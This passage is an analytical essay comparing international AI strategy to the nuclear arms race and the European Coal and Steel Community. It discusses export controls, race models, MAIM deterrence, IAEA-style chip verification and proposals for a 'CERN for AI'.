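# Arms race or coal and steel community: two historical analogies for AI strategy among states

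## The two analogies and where the comparison comes from

On 10 April 2018, twenty-five European states signed a declaration in Brussels on cooperation in artificial intelligence (AI). Two weeks later the legal scholar Christian Djeffal (2018), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way*, wrote that it resembled "the community of coal and steel" more than a nuclear arms race. Both comparisons refer to the years after the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear arsenals against each other, while six states, including recent enemies, placed two strategic industries under a common authority in the European Coal and Steel Community (the Community). Governments and scholars use these histories to describe how states develop AI, and each suggests a different strategy. A government that believes it is in an arms race will try to stay ahead of its rival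 or negotiate limits with it, while one that has the Community in mind will look for something to share and partners to share it with.

### The Declaration and the statements around it

The declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), covers three areas: Europe's technological and industrial capacity in AI, the social and economic changes that AI brings, and a legal and ethical framework based on the fundamental rights of the European Union (EU). Its fourteen commitments include agreements to consider funding AI research as a matter of priority, to reinforce research centres and support their pan-European dimension, to help build a network of "Digital Innovation Hubs", and to keep humans at the centre of AI's development and use. Norway signed although it is outside the EU, and so did the United Kingdom, which was about to leave. According to the European Commission's *EU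 Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Romania, Greece, Cyprus and Croatia had joined by July, which meant that every state then in the EU had signed.

Djeffal thought the document unusual because governments at the time mostly spoke of AI as a competition, and gave three examples. The best known is a remark by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, to students on 1 September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The American broadcaster VOA (2017) reported it as adding to a "digital arms race" between the United States and Russia. But Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that if Russia led, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it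 shares its nuclear technology.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had released a national AI plan that July. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and tied it to national defence. It also acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory and high-end chips, and it endorsed open-source sharing and a role for China in the global management of AI.

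The third example came from Theresa May, then the British prime minister, who told the World Economic Forum that the government was "establishing the UK as a world leader in Artificial Intelligence" (*PM's speech at Davos 2018*, May, 2018). The speech was largely about free trade, jobs and the regulation of technology companies, and it also called for rules on AI that all countries would share. Less than three months later, a minister in May's government signed the Brussels declaration, so Britain appears on both sides of Djeffal's contrast.

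These statements are weaker evidence of an arms race than they seem when listed together. All three express a wish to lead in a technology, but that is common in peacetime industry, and May named no rival. Djeffal was careful to attribute the arms race reading to other commentators. The Chinese plan is stronger evidence, since it treats AI as a matter of national security and describes other countries as doing the same.

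### The two histories in brief

In an arms race, rivals build up military power in response to each other, each afraid of falling behind. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. In 1946 it proposed to the United Nations that an international body control the technology, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Over the next four decades the two states accumulated tens of thousands of warheads. Scholars often explain such build-ups by the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind even if nobody wants a war. Washington and Moscow eventually negotiated arms control agreements, which limited their weapons while the rivalry continued.

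France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years, and both had used coal and steel to make their weapons. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under one authority that other countries could join. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg did so, and the treaty establishing the Community was in force from 1952 to 2002. The Community's executive, the High Authority, was independent of the member governments and supranational, meaning it could make decisions that bound member states without each one's consent. In 1957 the same six states signed the Treaties of Rome, from which today's EU descends.

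The six states integrated by placing resources, rules and decisions under common institutions. Cooperation is weaker because each state keeps its own control. Djeffal also relied on the idea of spillover, the claim that integrating one sector creates pressure to integrate others. In Djeffal's account, coal and steel led to a common market, and the market led to a political union.

The two histories overlap. The six founded the Community in the early years of the nuclear arms race, and all of them were on the American side. They integrated within the American bloc while its contest with the Soviet bloc went on. Both histories can therefore be true of the same state. In 1952, France was sharing control of its steel with Germany and also had a stake in the nuclear stand-off with Moscow.

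The Declaration of 2018 binds states less tightly than the Community did. It creates no common authority, and two EU commissioners who welcomed it said that the Commission would act as "a facilitator". The signatories agree to "exchange views" on research agendas, on ethics and law, and on labour markets, and in four more of the fourteen commitments they agree only to "contribute to" something, such as the network of innovation hubs. Data is the nearest thing in it to a pooled resource, and Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence* reported that data access was at the centre of the signatories' priorities. Yet the promise to open up public-sector data leaves existing rights, regulations and contracts untouched. Djeffal wrote that the states "agree to form" an integrated European approach, but in the text they "work towards" one. A stated reason for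 doing so is to make the EU more competitive, so the document that Djeffal held up against the language of competition was itself partly about competing with the rest of the world.

None of this refutes Djeffal, who called the Declaration an informal agreement and was describing where it was heading more than what it had achieved. The Declaration resembled the Coal and Steel Community in its hope of integration, but it had no counterpart to the institution that made the Community distinctive.

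### How a historical analogy works as an argument

People who compare AI to steel or to the bomb are usually arguing for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the general form of such arguments. A known case resembles a new case in certain respects and has some further feature, so the new case is inferred to have that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and how much support it gets depends on the kind of similarity.

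The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy that other planets might well support living creatures, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, several have moons, and they turn on an axis. These likenesses were real, but turning on an axis does not produce life, or is at least nowhere near enough to do so. For this reason, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished between the likenesses between two cases and the causal relations within each case. A good argument from analogy needs both, so the likenesses must be the ones that produced the outcome in the earlier case.

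The coal and steel argument compares AI to steel roughly because AI goes into both civilian and military products, as steel once did. If common control of mines and mills produced trust between former enemies, there is some reason to expect a similar result from common control of AI. But if that trust came mainly from fear of the Soviet Union, or from American troops and money, the inference would fail between states that lacked a common enemy or a protector, even if AI resembled steel in every physical respect.

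The arms race argument has the same structure, but people disagree about which outcome to apply to AI. The superpowers built enormous arsenals, yet they also signed treaties and never fought a nuclear war. Some people conclude from this history that a state must win the race, while others conclude that it must negotiate early. The table gives each analogy in its simplest form.

| | Nuclear arms race | Coal and steel |
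|---|---|---|
| Known case | United States and Soviet Union after 1945 | Six Western European states, 1952 to 2002 |
| Claimed likeness to AI | Rival powers want a technology that could shift the military balance | Many industries need the material, for peaceful and warlike products alike |
| Old outcome | Each side built up in response to the other | Former enemies came to trust each other and integrated further |
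| What must have caused it, if the inference is to hold | Fear of falling behind in such a technology | Common control of the two industries |

A difference between two episodes weakens an analogy only if it bears on what caused the outcome. Critics often just list differences, which is too easy because no two episodes match in everything. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* cites the historian David Hackett Fischer's remark that a "perfect analogy" is a contradiction in terms. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) draws a similar lesson from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's work on how officials use history: anyone who invokes a precedent is committed to definite claims about what mattered in it. The article suggests asking what new evidence would make the analogy implausible. For the arms race, that might be rivals holding back from military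 uses of AI without any agreement, and for coal and steel, it might be states pooling AI resources for years without coming to trust each other more.

### What leaders do with analogies

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to explain the American decision to intervene in Vietnam. Three precedents dominated the deliberations: the Korean War, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and the Munich agreement of 1938, by which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Khong argued that these analogies influenced the decision itself, as well as helping officials sell it. Historians had long suspected that politicians pick such parallels after they have already decided.

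*Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) explains that leaders use an analogy to define the problem they face, and that the analogy also supplies answers about how much is at stake, whether acting is moral, what to do and how likely it is to succeed. President Lyndon Johnson wrote in a private note on Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but to no effect. In Khong's account, analogies typically fail in this way. They highlight similarities and hide differences, and they often rest on a counterfactual that nobody can test, in this case that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938.

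Both AI analogies depend on a counterfactual. The coal and steel argument assumes that France and Germany would have stayed enemies, or at least become friends more slowly, without the Community. The arms race argument, when used to urge a state to win, assumes that a side that slowed down would have suffered for it. These assumptions are plausible but not established historical facts.

According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose explanations Mumford (2015) summarises in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, leaders choosing a precedent favour events they lived through, events that marked their generation, and the last war. Such habits probably play some part in the choice of analogies for AI. The EU grew out of the Community, and Djeffal recalled that speakers at an EU digital event in 2017, on the sixtieth anniversary of the Treaties of Rome, often likened digital technology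 to coal and steel. Officials readily think of their institution's founding story, as people in Washington do of the Cold War. Mumford himself complains that since the attacks of September 2001 politicians have increasingly used analogies to justify policies they had already settled on for ideological reasons. The temptation is understandable, since appeals to history can shift public opinion towards a foreign policy action by about 7 percent, according to a 2025 study reported in The Strategist.

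Khong did not conclude that leaders should ignore the past. The 2021 essay, about the rivalry between the United States and China, approves of a plan by two American officials, Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan. They rejected the Cold War as a model for that rivalry but still borrowed hotlines between militaries, codes of conduct, and arms control from it. Leaders can use methods from a historical period without expecting all of it to repeat.

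### Three positions on AI

There are three positions on the two comparisons. On the arms race view, states compete for AI much as they once competed for nuclear weapons, and any strategy has to start from the fear of falling behind. On the coal and steel view, AI is a resource that states can place under common institutions, and doing so would build trust between them. On the third view, AI differs so much from both nuclear weapons and steel that each comparison misleads governments.

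People disagree about whether the High Authority really brought peace and whether the superpowers could have avoided their arms build-up. They also disagree about whether states would pool AI as they pooled coal and steel. Coal and steel were old, well-understood industries, and states may not share a new technology while they still hope to gain an advantage from it. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed, which is a discouraging precedent.

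People also disagree about what kind of thing AI is. It is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that the whole economy uses, like electricity. Hatz (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that this is why most scholars in the field decline to call the competition over AI as a whole an arms race. But frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, also depends on compute, the computing power needed to train and run it. Compute consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres. Chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, so a government can count them, share them or refuse to sell them much more easily than it could with software. In this respect AI resembles steel and uranium.

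The remaining dispute is about what governments are doing now. Governments that withhold chips from a rival while building data centres with their allies would fit both analogies, just as Western Europe was part of both an arms race and a coal and steel community in 1952.

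## The case that AI is an arms race

People who see an arms race in AI expect the technology to determine which states are strongest, militarily and economically, and they think a state that gets ahead may stay ahead for good. They also doubt that anyone could check whether a rival was keeping a promise to slow down. If they are right on all these points, a state that holds back alone gives its rival a permanent victory.

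### Who makes the case

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental work. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The recommendation was the first in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted for. They wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project national priority. They argued that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power in its favour and profit from it far into the century.

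The commissioners' assessment of China was milder than their recommendation. According to the executive summary, the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, while China was having "mixed success". The summary describes a broad Chinese effort to use AI in the economy and the armed forces, which is some way short of a crash programme for AGI. The commissioners were urging the United States to speed up although it already led, largely because of what China might do.

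Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, had published a longer argument that June in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*. It is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. He expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that the leader might even find and disable its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

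The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological gap can decide a battle, but weaker evidence that a lead in AI would produce such a gap within a year or two, since the coalition had spent decades designing, building and practising with its weapons. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow things down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Dubach finds the dated predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions (*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*), and the case for a race depends on both.

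The claim that a lead could be permanent rests on AI's ability to do AI research. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leading state speeds up more than the state behind, and a gap of months may widen until nobody can close it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a "runaway advantage". Aschenbrenner adds that political power could become permanent too, because a dictator whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt.

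Aschenbrenner doubts that rivals can check each other, and has a better reason than simple distrust of Beijing. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have disarmed the other by cheating and building more. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be more like an agreement to hold no warheads. One secret programme could overturn it within months. Both sides would know this, so each would be tempted to cheat first. Aschenbrenner concludes that "breakout" is too easy for any treaty to hold, at least in the early phase.

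The Trump administration has expressed the race view mostly in slogans. It called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to that end. In September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But Trump did not define winning, and the definition matters for policy. A government has a reason to sell chips to China if it wants its companies to dominate the world market for AI, but a reason to withhold them if it wants to reach superintelligence first.

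### Amodei's argument for withholding chips

Amodei firmly opposes selling advanced AI chips to China. At Davos in January 2026 he said that such sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In his essay from the same month, he argues that chips and the machines that make them are the tightest bottleneck in building powerful AI. He says China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and he expects the decisive period to fall within those years. Export controls, a state's limits on selling such goods abroad, would therefore slow China down during that period. The democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully and still get there first.

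Unlike in the Commission's proposal, the lead here is meant partly to make slowing down possible. Amodei thought in January that stopping or substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and no one has a way to enforce an agreement on them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

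People who share the race view disagree about how much the chips matter. Aschenbrenner praised the export controls but doubted that they would be enough, because China could already make older chips that were adequate for AI, if costlier to use, and had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He worried more about theft, since a spy could pass on the key ideas behind a model in an hour's call. There is also disagreement about timing. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* weighs the advantage that controls preserve against the damage they do to other American interests, such as a dominant position in the world market. By that reasoning, strict controls make the most sense if the decisive moment is close. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls,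 as Chinese developers are among its competitors. That does not make Amodei wrong, but it is a reason to judge his argument by its premises rather than his standing.

Amodei has since changed his position on slowing down. In September 2026 he published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Washington to keep refusing China chips and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry dismissed his warning about a Chinese lead as fearmongering, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that by December Amodei was willing to support a pause in frontier development, but only if it was verifiable and included China, a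 condition that follows from seeing AI as a race, in which a side that pauses alone loses ground.

### The race as a game

The table below shows why someone might want everyone to pause but still refuse to pause alone. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers are illustrative and only rank the outcomes. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
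|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets −3 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The table looks the same from B's side, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

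Trust alone does not solve this problem. Let *p* be the probability that B restrains. A then expects 6*p* − 3 from restraint and 1 + 4*p* from racing. Racing is better by 4 − 2*p*, which is at least 2 even when A is certain that B will restrain, so evidence that China is not racing would not change A's choice. According to an article in Lawfare, Beijing discouraged its own AI developers from buying American H200 chips, though these were better than the domestic ones, and a country that wanted AGI above all else would have bought them. Someone who accepts the table can agree with that and still want to race, because racing against a rival that restrains yields 5. If Washington acts on this reasoning, Beijing has a new reason to race as well.

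Checking helps more than trust. Suppose B has a probability *q* of catching A's cheating early enough to start racing too, leaving each with a payoff of 1. Cheating is then worth 5 − 4*q* to A on average. If *q* is above one half, this is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so A does better to keep the agreement as long as B does. With these payoffs, inspectors need only a better than even chance of catching a cheat in time. Amodei's insistence on verification makes sense in these terms, and Aschenbrenner's claim about breakout means, in effect, that *q* would be low.

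Rivals who play such a game year after year can sometimes sustain restraint without inspectors, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. The Cold War had many rounds, but there would be no next round if a lead in AI became permanent, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that it would. The table also leaves out any disaster that would strike both states at once, and including one can change the answer.

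### Formal models of technology races

Economists and political scientists have built fuller models in which racing also makes the technology less safe. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assume several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The probability of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

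In the simplest case, two teams know each other's skill, the leader has an advantage *d*, and the enmity between them is *e*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*). The follower could instead cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, finish first, and expect about *s* − *d*, which is better for it whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The highest safety the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore *d*/*e*, or full safety if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity. With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the advantage to 0.4 lowers that chance to 60 percent, and so does halving the enmity instead.

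Aschenbrenner and Amodei both rely on the effect of the lead, *d*. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years because a lead of two months would leave no margin for safety, and Amodei's buffer is the same idea. Neither says much about enmity, *e*. Export controls may widen an American lead, but if they also convince Beijing that an American victory would be a catastrophe, the added enmity cancels some or all of the safety gained in the model. A policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would not change the risk.

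Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win, which it could not do without seeing the gap. Openness between rivals therefore does not always calm a race, although openness about whether each side is keeping to an agreed limit is a different matter.

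Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) model states instead of teams. As Hatz summarises it, their model combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the features of a patent race, in which nobody knows when the breakthrough will come and the first to reach it gains most. Each state weighs gaining power against the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, because a state that is only just ahead may lose everything by waiting until a system is safer, while a state far ahead has time to wait.

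Their other result is that safety research can raise the overall risk, because it encourages states to deploy systems sooner. As an invented example, suppose a new system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if a state deploys it today, and 5 percent after another year of testing. At 20 percent, the state waits. Then researchers find a technique that halves today's risk to 10 percent. The state now judges the risk worth taking and deploys at once, so the world faces a 10 percent risk instead of 5 percent. Safety research does not always have this effect, and without a race the state would have used the new technique and still spent the extra year testing. But the result counts against the hope that better safety techniques will make a close race harmless.

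Both models assume that the contestants know they are in a race and want to win it. They can show what follows from rivalry, but not how strong the rivalry between Washington and Beijing is.

### Three policies from one precedent

Among people who accept the nuclear comparison, some want a Manhattan Project for AI, some want mutual deterrence, and others take nuclear arms control treaties as their model.

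Aschenbrenner sees nuclear history as a success for leadership. The United States got the bomb first, and later offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the weapons. He proposes a similar approach to superintelligence. Once it is clear that the United States and its allies will win, they would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a coalition that would try to draw in other states from the start. Democracies would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries, and countries that met the coalition's standards could join later. Members would cooperate within the bloc but keep full authority over their own affairs, so the proposal stops short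 of integration.

A plan to win first and negotiate afterwards could provoke an attack before the race is won. A state has its strongest reason to attack when its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage, and Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". The lead might also be shorter than planned. Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, found that Soviet spies had got through the project's security. Ord concluded that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, would let the key ideas of AI leak, leaving rivals close behind and little time for safety work.

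**Deterrence.** In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the danger in that interval to create stability. During the Cold War neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. The proposed counterpart for AI is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Large AI projects need data centres, power and staff, all of which a capable state can attack. If one state tries to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project, at first by hacking into it to spoil the model's training and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Because every government expects this, none tries. In the table, a state that races alone would therefore no longer get its 5.

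A nuclear power could wait for an attack and then retaliate, but under MAIM rivals have to act before the superintelligence exists. Most of the objections to MAIM follow from that difference. Rivals must notice the project in time and agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. AI improves by small steps, so it is harder to say which step would justify an attack than to recognise a missile launch. Sabotage might only delay a project that has copies of its work elsewhere, or drive it underground. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that several assumptions must hold for the arrangement to be both necessary and sufficient, though he would find it "highly not crazy" if they did.

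Seth Baum and colleagues (2022), also in Hatz's review, suggest using deterrence to protect essential AI infrastructure. States would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked it, so that rival AI powers could live side by side in relative peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, by contrast, want data centres to be vulnerable. Both proposals draw on the same theory of nuclear deterrence, and a government choosing between them would have to decide whether it fears a rival's superintelligence more than a war over data centres.

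**Agreed limits.** The third reading takes arms control as the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants and promotes peaceful uses of the technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues called for an international body for AI like the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out how such institutions might fit together.

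Belfield's plan would first have national governments require companies to report their largest training runs and submit them to safety tests. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national rules, promote research and share the benefits of AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give states an incentive to adopt the rules by letting them import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. To make this enforceable, every such chip would have an identity number and a registry entry, and inspectors would make random checks. An auditor could also send coded challenges to chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor could find this out without learning what the chip was computing.

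Belfield thinks the nuclear comparison works well here because the supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. The goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. But the plan assumes that progress will keep requiring more compute. If developers found much more efficient methods, or learned to spread a training run over many small sites, a state could cheat with far fewer chips and the controls would become much less effective.

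Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's programme to share civilian nuclear technology. As Hatz describes it, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold chips and other essential inputs from non-members. O'Keefe, Belfield and Amodei all want a club that rewards members with chips. Critics of the nuclear order have long complained that it divided the world into insiders and outsiders, and an AI club could do the same.

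It is harder to say whether China would join. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's technological lead, as Moscow thought the American plan of 1946 would. They say the NPT became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to win first and agree on rules afterwards. It also suggests a long wait, and Belfield acknowledges that building these institutions may take years or decades. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of months to be decisive, so if he is right about the speed of AI, the treaties would come too late.

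## The case for integration on the coal and steel model

Under arms control, each rival keeps its own programme and somebody has to check it. States that integrate their programmes run part of them jointly, so each can see much of what its partners are doing and loses something if it leaves. Djeffal argued that this had worked for coal and steel and might work for AI. Several groups have since designed joint AI institutions in some detail.

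### Djeffal's argument

The comparison takes up about a paragraph of Djeffal's article and has four steps: two similarities between steel and AI, and two causal claims.

Djeffal wrote that data goes into training many AI systems as coal goes into making steel. The analogy holds only loosely, because furnaces use up coal, which gave France and Germany something to fight over, while two countries can train on the same data at the same time. Chips would have been a closer match, since a chip in use for one country's model is unavailable for another's. Djeffal did not mention chips, but the later designs all pool compute.

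The other similarity is that steel and AI both have peaceful and military uses. Steel can be made into swords or ploughshares, and AI can run nursing robots or automated weapons. This similarity matters more to the argument because steel's dual use was part of the reason for pooling it. Schuman (1950), in *Declaration by Robert Schuman*, said that the coal and steel regions had long made munitions and had been their "most constant victims". A ban on weapons factories would not have been enough, since a steelworks that makes rails one year can make gun barrels the next.

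The third step in Djeffal's argument is a causal claim, that pooling the two industries under a supranational authority was "a key factor to establish mutual trust". Djeffal therefore concludes that it might be better for states to explore, design and use AI together as well as share what they know about it. Djeffal does not explain why joint production should build trust that an exchange of knowledge would not. A plausible reason is that a state can publish research and still keep its best work secret, but it cannot easily switch a shared plant to military production without its partners noticing.

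Schuman made a stronger claim, that shared production would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". States that each keep an industry in reserve can come to trust each other, but they still have the means to fight. For AI, Schuman's version would require the members to give up their separate frontier programmes, which Djeffal does not ask them to do.

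The last step, spillover, is also a causal claim. Djeffal matches the three areas of the 2018 Declaration to the three stages from the Community to political union. But those stages came one after another over decades, and Djeffal praises the Declaration for dealing with every area at once. If states are already working on every area, it is hard to see how cooperation in one would spill over into another. Schuman wanted to start with deep integration at "one limited but decisive point". The Declaration was broad and shallow by comparison, so even if spillover explains what happened after 1952, it gives little reason to expect the same from the Declaration.

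Djeffal also liked the European plan for research because it had no single centre. China was planning to spend $2.1 billion on a technology park of about 55 hectares in Beijing, while Europe would connect many centres, perhaps including a Franco-German one. Djeffal argued that collaboration is necessary in a federal system and only possible in a centralised one. This is a fair political point, since partners who need each other have a reason to stay. But a decentralised structure has proved awkward for anyone designing a laboratory to train very large models.

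### CERN and Airbus as models

The detailed plans for pooling AI are named after institutions other than the Community. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources", as European states do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *The AI revolution could make or break European integration*, published by the Brussels think tank EPC, calls for a common European AI agenda and, like Djeffal, connects it to the future of integration as a whole.

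People use the popular label "CERN for AI" for quite different things. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, the Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under that name. Some would test other people's models for safety, some would secure computing power for Europe, and some would build frontier models themselves.

Using CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents instead of the Community changes the argument. Both show that European states can share the cost of something too expensive for any one of them, but neither has authority over its members' industries. The purpose has also changed, because Schuman wanted to prevent a war between the members, while most of the new plans join states that are already friends and want to depend less on the United States and China. Like the Community, these groups would still compete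 with outsiders.

### Four designs

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has produced the most detailed plan. Its September 2024 paper *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over three years. The institution would bring in about 3,000 staff and buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", housed on at most five sites. Its main task would be to invent AI that people can trust, which *CERN for AI* treats as an unsolved scientific problem.

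The follow-up report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the founders be the states of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members with access only to the less sensitive work. Each full member would send one political representative to a board. Voting power could depend partly on each country's investment, major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the European Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. The board would appoint the director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but it would not handle daily management.

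Petropoulos and colleagues point to the original CERN as a precedent for how members might leave. Its members commit money for at least seven years and are then free, in theory, to withdraw. Petropoulos and colleagues also want rules for suspending members and, in extreme cases, expelling them, for example if they pass on technology without permission.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), a group led from Oxford, propose a wider membership. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Relying on American or Chinese AI would let the supplier raise prices, copy sensitive data or cut them off, while avoiding it would leave them behind economically and militarily. The paper therefore recommends that they pool their chips and researchers at a few central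 sites and share the cost of preparing training data. Appointed managers would make decisions quickly under the oversight of member states, and the founders would settle voting, licensing and the terms of membership.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes joining companies and laboratories more than governments. Each participating country, among them Canada, Germany, Japan and Singapore, would put forward a "national entity", which could be a private company such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. Together these entities would form a Public AI Company that trains the base models, shares computing power and sells one product under a shared brand. Each entity would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft bought from Airbus. The company's structure is undecided and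 could be a merger, a cooperative or a federation. The paper also calls for clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company misses them.

Of the four, only Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose bringing the main rivals together. They begin by contrasting AI with ordinary weapons. A state gains from agreeing to hold fewer missiles because it can spend the money on schools or hospitals. But a state that gave up frontier AI would lose medicines, inventions and wealth along with the weapons, and they think no state would accept that.

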